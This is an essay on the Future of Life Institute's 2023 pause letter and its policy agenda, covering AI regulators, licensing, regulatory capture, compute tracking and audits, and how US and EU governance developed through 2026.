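# The Future of Life Institute's Pause Letter: Were Its Policy Demands the Right Agenda for Governing AI?

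## What the letter demanded and how it was received

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a short open letter about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, dated the letter 22 March and released it a week later. OpenAI had just launched GPT-4, a more advanced successor to the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. In the letter's best-known sentence, FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI had counted 27,565 signatures by early May and put the figure above 30,000 by September.

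The laboratories did not pause. In *The Pause Letter*, a look back at the year after the letter, FLI's executive director Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But the letter also made lasting demands about how to govern AI, and governments have since enacted versions of several of them. The merits of those demands don't depend on whether the pause was a good idea.

### The pause and the governance paragraph

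FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard whose wording comes from criminal law.

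The governance measures were to proceed "in parallel" with the pause and had no end date. FLI wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public funding for technical safety research. It also wanted watermarks (detectable signals in AI output or in a model itself) and provenance records, which show where a piece of content came from, to help tell real media from synthetic and trace leaked models. Finally, it wanted well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption it expected from AI, especially to democracy.

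The letter states its seven demands in a few words each, so a legislator who agreed with all of them would still not have known what to draft. On liability, for example, it contains only the phrase "liability for AI-caused harm."

FLI supplied the detail on 12 April, in a fourteen-page paper for policymakers, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The April 2023 brief makes seven recommendations:

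1. Require independent audits and certification for certain AI systems.
2. Regulate access to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.
3. Set up capable national AI agencies.
4. Establish liability for harm that AI causes.
5. Prevent and trace leaks of AI models.
6. Spend more public money on technical safety research.
7. Develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

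Both lists have seven entries, but they do not match. FLI split the letter's demand for watermarks and provenance in two, so that leaked models and synthetic media each got a recommendation. It dropped the demand for institutions to handle economic and political disruption. The brief's introduction mentions that AI could destabilise labour markets, but none of its recommendations address this.

The brief is much more specific than the letter, as its research recommendation shows. FLI contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate that about 100 people were working full-time on making AI safe, though it conceded in a footnote that the true number is probably higher. It recommended funding research on alignment (getting systems to act on their designers' intentions), reliability in unexpected circumstances, and methods for explaining how a model reaches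 its output. It also proposed that if governments built national AI laboratories, at least a quarter of the resources should go to technical safety.

FLI did the same for the other items. It turned liability into a rule that developers of general-purpose systems must pay for resulting harm even if they were not careless. It turned the tracking of compute into a requirement for a risk assessment before anyone could access large amounts of it. It borrowed a list of powers for the regulator from the economist Anton Korinek. FLI stated that the recommendations stood whether or not the laboratories paused, and admitted that six months might not be enough to carry them out. So within three weeks of the letter's date, FLI itself was treating the agenda as separable from the pause.

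### Why people signed

Very few signatories contributed to the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote it in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of agreement with any particular line, and the reasons people gave for signing matter more.

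Bengio's reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* were mostly about governance. He thought the technology companies were unlikely to be persuaded. He argued that governments had to move faster because laws and societies take time to change, while commercial competition after ChatGPT had sped up AI development. He feared disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because without it the least careful firm gains an advantage. He was wary of letting remote existential risks dominate, and wrote that harm to people alive today was more tangible and should not be put aside.

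Russell's argument was closer to the letter's. He argued in the *Guardian* that governments must step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks, according to a summary by his research centre, CHAI (*AI has much to offer humanity*, 2023). He also compared AI with nuclear power, in a remark that FLI printed at the front of the April 2023 brief. He said the Chernobyl accident wrecked the nuclear industry as well as destroying lives, so precautions serve the industry too.

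Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, signed for nearly the opposite reason. He was worried about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). He did not expect machines to improve themselves beyond human control any time soon.

Some signatories came from public policy. In *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*, Allen (2023), a Harvard political theorist, doubted that American democracy could handle the technology. She called for public investment in third-party audits, faster work on technical standards, and "compute governance", a list close to FLI's. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed as well. In the same week, his centre asked the Federal Trade Commission, the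 American consumer-protection agency, to stop new releases of GPT models. This request was more immediate than anything in the letter because it relied on existing law and targeted a product already on sale.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student project, is the only systematic look at the signatories' motives among these accounts. Struckman and Kupiec, who were taking a course on applied data science at MIT, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, who ranged from retired academics to chief executives. The interviewees read and approved what the paper reports about them.

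Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They signed to help cautious developers justify their caution, to alert the public, or to prompt regulators to act. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.

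They agreed only that there should be some regulation. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted the power to inspect a model's data and training but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, favoured strong rules for industry so long as they left research alone. Vardi and two others raised the idea of treating advanced AI like nuclear or biological weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to build.

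Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and biased, because everyone in it had signed the letter and most of the people they wrote to did not contribute. Their questionnaire had two questions on whether a moratorium was necessary or likely, but none on audits, liability, watermarks or any other measure in the governance paragraph. The study is therefore decent evidence that early signatories cared more about regulation than about the pause, but no evidence that they wanted FLI's regulations in particular.

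*A call to action on very powerful AI* (European Parliament, 2023) was the reply that mattered most for policy. Twelve members of the Parliament working on the AI Act, the EU's AI law then under negotiation, published it in April. They belonged to five political groups and included both of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. These legislators found the letter's governance paragraph more useful than its call for a pause. They did not endorse the pause and disagreed with some of FLI's "more alarmist statements", but they accepted what they took to be the core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They also admitted that their own bill had a gap, because they had designed it around specific high-risk uses and a general-purpose model has no single use. They therefore promised rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks,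 and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a global summit.

### Objections to the whole agenda

Several of the letter's sharpest critics liked some of its policies. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) includes reactions from the day the letter was released. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said that the letter's hypotheticals had little grounding in how large models work, but he strongly endorsed independent auditing of those models. The linguist Emily Bender found the text "dripping with AI hype", though she agreed with parts of the policy proposals. Much of the hostility was toward the way the letter described AI. The objections that follow go further, because they would change what a government ought to do.

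James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told reporters that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously, according to GBH. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She was right, and FLI began to address the problem within days. In its FAQ of 31 March, it suggested that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

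The April 2023 brief answers much of the rest by specifying which systems need an audit, what an agency may do and who pays for harm. It also addresses some ways around the rules, such as that of Chinese companies that had rented chips through cloud services when they could not import them. But FLI left the threshold for a "large" amount of compute to the future agency, and it did not explain how that agency would stay independent of the firms it supervised.

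The brief appeared three weeks after the date on the letter and two weeks after its release, so the letter's first critics and signatories could not have taken it into account. An early signature on the letter therefore does not show that the signer supported the brief's proposals, such as strict liability.

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence of profound risks. Bender, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, objected on different grounds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute devoted to AI's effects on people, places the harm in the present, in the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems. It calls for regulation to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative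 labour practices. It supports a number of FLI's recommendations, including provenance and watermarking, and notes that the four had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Less of this holds up against the April 2023 brief than one might expect. FLI's opening example of why audits matter is a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic minorities. FLI also wanted national agencies to record incidents such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial-recognition error. A long passage on consumer harm covers assistants that quietly favour one airline or the more profitable drug, and FLI proposed a legal duty to put the user's interests first.

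The objection does hold on labour and on the disclosure of training data. None of the seven recommendations concerns the people who label data and filter toxic content for AI companies, some of them for less than two dollars an hour, or the artists whose work companies used without payment. At least one signatory, the roboticist Alan Winfield, was angry about the treatment of content moderators when Struckman and Kupiec interviewed him, so FLI could have found the issue among its own signatories. FLI did propose some transparency, since the agency could set reporting requirements and would publish lessons from its assessments. But the first quotation in the brief is a complaint that nobody outside the companies knows what AI systems are trained on, and FLI did not recommend that developers disclose it.

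In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that FLI treated AI as something to contain, like nuclear weapons or human cloning, and that containment suited it poorly. Language models cost orders of magnitude less to build than nuclear weapons, the cost was falling fast, and the know-how had already spread. A compressed four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. Kapoor and Narayanan expected new risks to come mainly from the thousands of applications that companies were connecting to existing models. They proposed regulating AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant. They also expected the letter to help the companies it was meant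 to restrain.

Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that FLI exaggerated what AI could do is harder to defend after more than three years of rapid progress. Their argument about containment does not depend on that complaint, though, and needs a separate answer. FLI's April 2023 brief combines containment with product safety and consumer protection. Audits of systems that affect people's rights, liability for harm, disclosure that a customer is talking to a chatbot, and a duty of loyalty to users would normally count as product safety or consumer protection. The brief even discussed the plug-ins that worried Kapoor and Narayanan, as a complication for liability. The two sides do disagree about the brief's proposals to control compute and prevent leaks, which are containment measures.

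FLI replies that better chips and algorithms will make training cheaper, but that the most powerful systems will probably remain too expensive for all but the richest developers. Governments may therefore be able to monitor the few firms at the frontier but not control older capabilities once they can run on a laptop. In that case, controls on compute would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and the usefulness of that delay would depend on whether anyone used it to prepare.

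Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the letter was "asking for too little" to solve the problem, though he allowed that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. In longer extracts published under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the compute anyone may use for training, keep lowering the cap as algorithms become more efficient, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

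Much of FLI's proposed enforcement was the same as Yudkowsky's. FLI also wanted governments to monitor data centres, and chips that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. But FLI would let a laboratory train its model after completing a satisfactory risk assessment, and Yudkowsky thought no such assessment could be worth much. He argued that making superhuman AI safe might take thirty years or more, and that a failure on the first try would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

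FLI's brief did not answer Yudkowsky's objection. It mentioned threats to human existence as the most harrowing possibility and then proposed incident records, published lessons and compensation after harm, which make sense if regulators can learn from mistakes. These measures are close to useless if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, but if he is wrong, his own plan is reckless, since he accepted some risk of nuclear war. A commenter on the forum's page called the plan consistent for someone who thinks catastrophe is more than 99% likely on the present course, and insane for someone who, like the commenter, puts the chance below 20%. Regulatory design cannot settle a disagreement that large. Still, Yudkowsky's policy would need a good part of FLI's first, because a government cannot enforce a halt if it cannot see who is training what.

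### What FLI asked for later

FLI's demands hardened over time. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, September 2023) called for registration of large accumulations of computing resources, rigorous audits for risks and biases, and deployment licences, which developers would get only by proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. The April 2023 brief had left the decision about release to accredited auditors, whereas licensing gives it to the state. In the September piece, Marcus complained that there had been much talk and no new laws, while Allen found the effort by public-sector leaders encouraging.

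Twelve months after the letter, Aguirre called its measures "more urgent than ever". He gave credit for President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI safety summit in Britain and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act, but found that companies still faced little or no liability when people used their systems to hurt others. His restated agenda includes regulators, audits, liability, research funding and the institutions for coping with disruption that the brief had left out, but omits watermarks and the tracking of compute. He also went beyond governance, arguing that the benefits of AI do not require vastly more powerful and opaque systems and that the world should invest in narrower, controllable ones.

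That argument leads naturally to a ban, and in October 2025 FLI backed one. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists Steve Bannon, Richard Branson and Prince Harry among the other backers. A halt with no fixed end goes well beyond the six-month pause and set of institutions FLI had asked for in 2023, and is much nearer to what Yudkowsky had demanded when he declined to sign that letter. He wanted to stop every large training run, however, while the statement targets superintelligence. When world leaders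 at the United Nations called for restraint in the superintelligence race in September 2026, FLI welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination and added that the situation required practical solutions.

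## A dedicated regulator, licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

Most of the letter's demands depend on the first, a regulator, because somebody has to read the audits, monitor computing power and step in when a model looks dangerous. The April 2023 brief borrowed powers for the regulator from Anton Korinek's blueprint, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, which Brookings published in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT was released.

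### What the agency would do

Korinek's main example was Facebook. Its recommendation system was very good at keeping people engaged, as the company wanted, but he argued that it harmed the rest of society, for instance by worsening the mental health of teenage girls. He called this a problem of social control, as distinct from a problem of direct control, in which a system does not do what even its own operator wants. His proposed agency, the AI Control Council, would fund research on direct control and have four powers to deal with social control.

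The regulator would monitor AI development and set the threshold for oversight, using criteria such as the compute behind a system or the number of people it reaches. It could require developers above the threshold to assess the effects of their systems, and could run its own audits and experiments. For example, the maker of a biomedical tool might have to assess whether the tool could help someone create a new pathogen, and the maker of a language model whether the model could manipulate consumers. If an assessment revealed a danger, the regulator could order the developer to reduce it and check that the developer complied. It would also publish what it learned, so that other developers would know what to look for and customers and investors could avoid careless firms.

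Korinek's proposal does not require developers to ask permission. They may proceed unless an assessment gives the agency a reason to intervene. He set no size threshold for systems and no limit on acceptable risk, leaving both to the agency's judgement. That is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it makes the results depend heavily on the quality of the agency's staff.

### One agency or the existing ones

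The Future of Life Institute argued for an agency in only one sentence of the brief, saying that it would consolidate expertise and reduce the risk of a regulatory patchwork. Korinek noted that the United States created new bodies for aviation and nuclear power when those technologies were young, and he thought AI might prove more powerful than either. He also thought that existing regulators left gaps and mostly acted after the harm, which is too late if people have died. AI experts are also scarce, and a single agency with an important mission could presumably hire them more easily than a dozen agencies could.

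The alternative is to leave AI to the regulators that already know the industries where people use it. In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." In 2023, the British government similarly ruled out a new AI agency and asked its existing regulators to consider common principles such as safety and fairness.

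The best evidence for this side comes from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article on whether the popular proposals are feasible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already licenses AI. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. A central licensing body would have to build up the same experience or draw on the FDA's.

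Korinek had anticipated much of this. Where an agency already regulates a field, his council would only advise, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would still handle a self-driving car crash. The council would take cases that fall under no agency or under several. In his example, the council and the securities regulator would together investigate a social network that shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to move the market.

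This division seems right, and it matters more for frontier models than it did for Facebook. No sector regulator has an obvious reason to examine a frontier model before its release, which is the gap the European Parliament's negotiators had found in their own bill. But a new agency would add little to the regulation of a hospital's diagnostic software.

### From an agency to a licence

Under AI licensing, the law would forbid a developer to train or release a model without a regulator's approval. The letter asked only for regulators, and neither it nor the April 2023 brief called for licensing by name.

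By 30 May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) was already calling for the most powerful systems to be licensed, on the model of the FDA. Auditors would examine a developer's safety and security plans before a large training run. Before release, the developer would have to provide evidence that the system posed no undue risk and that its benefits outweighed its harms. Monitoring would continue after release, as it does for drugs.

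In October, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's open letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) supported a tiered licensing system like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had just proposed. The senators wanted a new body that would let only licensed companies work on models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). The letter suggested an oversight body similar to NHTSA, which is an odd choice because NHTSA does not license cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency can order recalls afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of the drug-style approval FLI had asked for in May.

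Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing would work for general-purpose models even if the regulator were not captured. A licence needs a standard, and a good safety standard tests a product under realistic conditions, as a crash test does for cars. This is hard for a general-purpose model because it has no typical use. Developers also update their models constantly, so the regulator has to decide how large a change requires a new licence. The FDA has begun to approve some future updates to medical devices in advance, but not changes of setting or patient population. Delay is another problem, because a model that comes out ten months late is close to obsolete. The FDA's median review of a drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was about ten months, perhaps because the agency accepted weaker evidence.

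Some of their other worries are less convincing now. They feared that the number of models needing a licence would grow until it overwhelmed the regulator, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. They also compared the alarm over AI with an earlier panic about synthetic biology that came to little. That comparison has been harder to defend since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented and describes how they changed attitudes in a White House that had dismissed such risks for months.

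Evasion remains a serious problem. American licensing rules do not bind laboratories in China, and Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download.

### Three routes to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the firms they should restrain. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2023 that the letter would help AI companies, and critics have since made the same charge against licensing. The charge combines three mechanisms, and a response to one may not answer the others.

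The simplest argument is about fixed costs. An audit or a safety report may cost a small firm about as much as it costs a large one. Suppose compliance cost every developer $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a firm that makes $500 million, but 50% for one that makes $10 million, which would probably put the smaller firm out of business. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of pre-release approval much more easily than a start-up can.

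Approval is also a barrier to entry, even for a firm that can afford the paperwork, because the incumbent keeps selling its approved model while the challenger waits. Guha and colleagues point to the drug industry, which has little competition and where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, so it overstates the cost of approval. But they are right that a licence with onerous enough conditions becomes a partial ban.

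The last mechanism is regulators' dependence on the companies for expertise, which can lead to capture without bribery. A regulator cannot judge a frontier model without knowing how such models work, and most of the people who know work for the companies. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant firms, which have their own interests.

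A threshold almost completely solves the problem of fixed costs. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, covered only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as ArcaMax reported. In the invented example, the small firm would then pay nothing, and a firm that had just crossed the line would pay about 1%. A compute threshold gives the same relief to anyone who does not train very large models. But a revenue threshold, unlike a compute threshold, exempts a start-up with rich investors and no sales even if it trains a frontier model. Guha and colleagues make a similar point about a Senate bill that would have licensed only platforms with many users and high sales, noting that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

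Thresholds help less with approval delays. A challenger that reaches the frontier still has to wait, although a firm that can pay for a frontier training run can probably survive the delay. Thresholds do nothing to reduce the regulator's dependence on the companies it supervises, and may well increase it, because a regulator with five companies to supervise will learn the subject from them, hire from them and lose staff to them.

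Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens many entrenched groups, including lawyers, schools, banks, media companies and the healthcare industry. Any of them might want a central regulator to hold AI back. The agency could then be too strict for reasons unrelated to safety, and limiting AI companies' influence over it would not prevent this.

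### What the companies did

If licensing protects incumbents, they should have wanted it, and at first some did. But neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Sundar Pichai of Google embraced the letter itself. Pichai said on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* that its concerns deserved to be heard but that a pause could not work without governments. Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

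A month later, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Researchers at OpenAI suggested requiring developers to get a licence before widely deploying any model that posed severe enough risks to public safety. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also supported the Blumenthal-Hawley regime in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. The charge of regulatory capture was reasonable at this point, because the firm with the leading model was asking the government to decide who could compete with it.

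By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position, telling another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If the simple version of the capture theory were right, he would have supported that requirement, because OpenAI was by then a much larger incumbent with more to gain from a barrier to entry. A more cynical reading that fits both statements is that he adjusted to the politics. In 2023 regulation looked likely and OpenAI stood to benefit from helping to write it, but by 2025 the Trump administration was set on winning the race with China and removing burdensome rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this change.

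Lobbying is better evidence than testimony, and much of the lobbying opposed regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those three downplayed the idea. One of the two said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars.

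The interviewees said that trade associations generally opposed any rules for general-purpose AI. They also described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute thresholds. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence they mentioned most, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, a company that publishes its own safety policy gives legislators a ready-made idea of what a reasonable rule looks like.

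Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American policy. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The study is still useful because it treats capture as something that can produce too little regulation as well as too much. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, which can include the failure to pass a law. Opposing every AI law for fear of capture may therefore give the companies what they want.

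Laboratory leaders changed position again in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

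Sacks's charge is weak on the first two mechanisms. Amodei's rules are for frontier laboratories, so small firms would escape the cost, and a compulsory wait hurts whoever is ahead by giving rivals time to catch up. The charge is stronger on dependence, because a company that helps to write the rules can make its own practices the standard. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large firms might want this, since their competitors would then have to spend money to match them. Anthropic has also proposed a bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. A high threshold and a single regulator would both suit a developer, though there are also honest reasons to want them.

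The obvious remedy is to let companies advise the government without giving them the power to decide. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy non-profit in Washington, sent the Senate a letter, which FLI signed, asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside the industry. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* borrows from campaigns against the tobacco and oil industries and calls for binding rules on contacts between officials and companies.

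### What exists now

Europe has come closest to Korinek's agency. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act's 2024 text lets the Commission demand information and evaluate models. From August 2026, it also lets the Commission fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model. The Act does not create a licence, so a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the Commission but need not wait for permission.

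The United States has no equivalent. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel anyone to take part. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

The United States also has a newer review process, whose rules are not public. President Trump ordered officials to create it on 2 June 2026, and in August the White House presented it to a handful of large companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the terms from sources and other press reports. Developers may voluntarily submit a nearly finished model for review for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but apparently defines neither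 phrase clearly. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the government may keep the benchmarks for that decision secret. Various officials run the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, seem to fall outside the framework, so their developers may have no way to earn that approval. The exclusion means fewer obstacles for firms trying to catch up, but it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

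In a separate letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked for the framework to be published. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture". The charge is stronger here than it was against FLI's agenda, because a few firms know the rules and their competitors have to guess, whereas Korinek's agency would have published what it learned.

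### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for a regulator with legal powers, none of which had become law. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The proposals differ in how much a developer must do before the government intervenes.

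Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version reworked part of the Great American AI Act and would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to whom the largest developers would report serious incidents. Bullock had judged the June draft harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. He called the July bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by Trahan's office. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the minimum that FLI and its allies asked for in September.

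Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what FLI wanted in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement also makes it the most open to the objection about barriers to entry, since a slow regulator could delay a challenger's model without finding anything wrong with it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further in a different way, by letting the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some harms. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this field.

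A fourth proposal may matter more than any of these because the Senate majority leader, John Thune, is helping to negotiate it with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms in September, before the senators had published a draft. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also override state AI laws, whereas the other three would leave stronger state laws in place.

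A regulator's power to block models is of little use unless its staff can tell which ones to block. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal to require assessment before release. The requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. Without them, the agency would have to delay releases or rely on developers' own claims about what their models can do.

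## Tracking computing power and auditing models

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models must also be able to find them and assess their risks. FLI proposed controls on compute so that governments would know who was training large models, and independent audits so that they would know how risky those models were.

### Why compute is easier to track

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and people can change jobs, so a government is unlikely to be able to track them. Compute is easier to track because it is physical. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips for months, and the chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. They also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. In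 the brief, the Future of Life Institute added that the compute behind a general-purpose system largely correlates with its capabilities and the size of its risks.

FLI wanted access to large amounts of compute to depend on a risk assessment that included a plan for reducing harm and considered what other companies might build on the model. Cloud providers and high-volume sellers of hardware would have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Governments would monitor how data centres in their territory used compute, and chip firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) would alert regulators to unauthorised large runs. FLI pointed out that American export licences covered only certain destinations, so they did not help detect large clusters being assembled inside the United States.

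President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted a milder version. It required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. It also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. Even while the order was in force, developers only had to report a run, whereas FLI had wanted a risk assessment before the run could start.

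### Counting a training run

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

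Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula is accurate enough for this purpose. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives the same figure.

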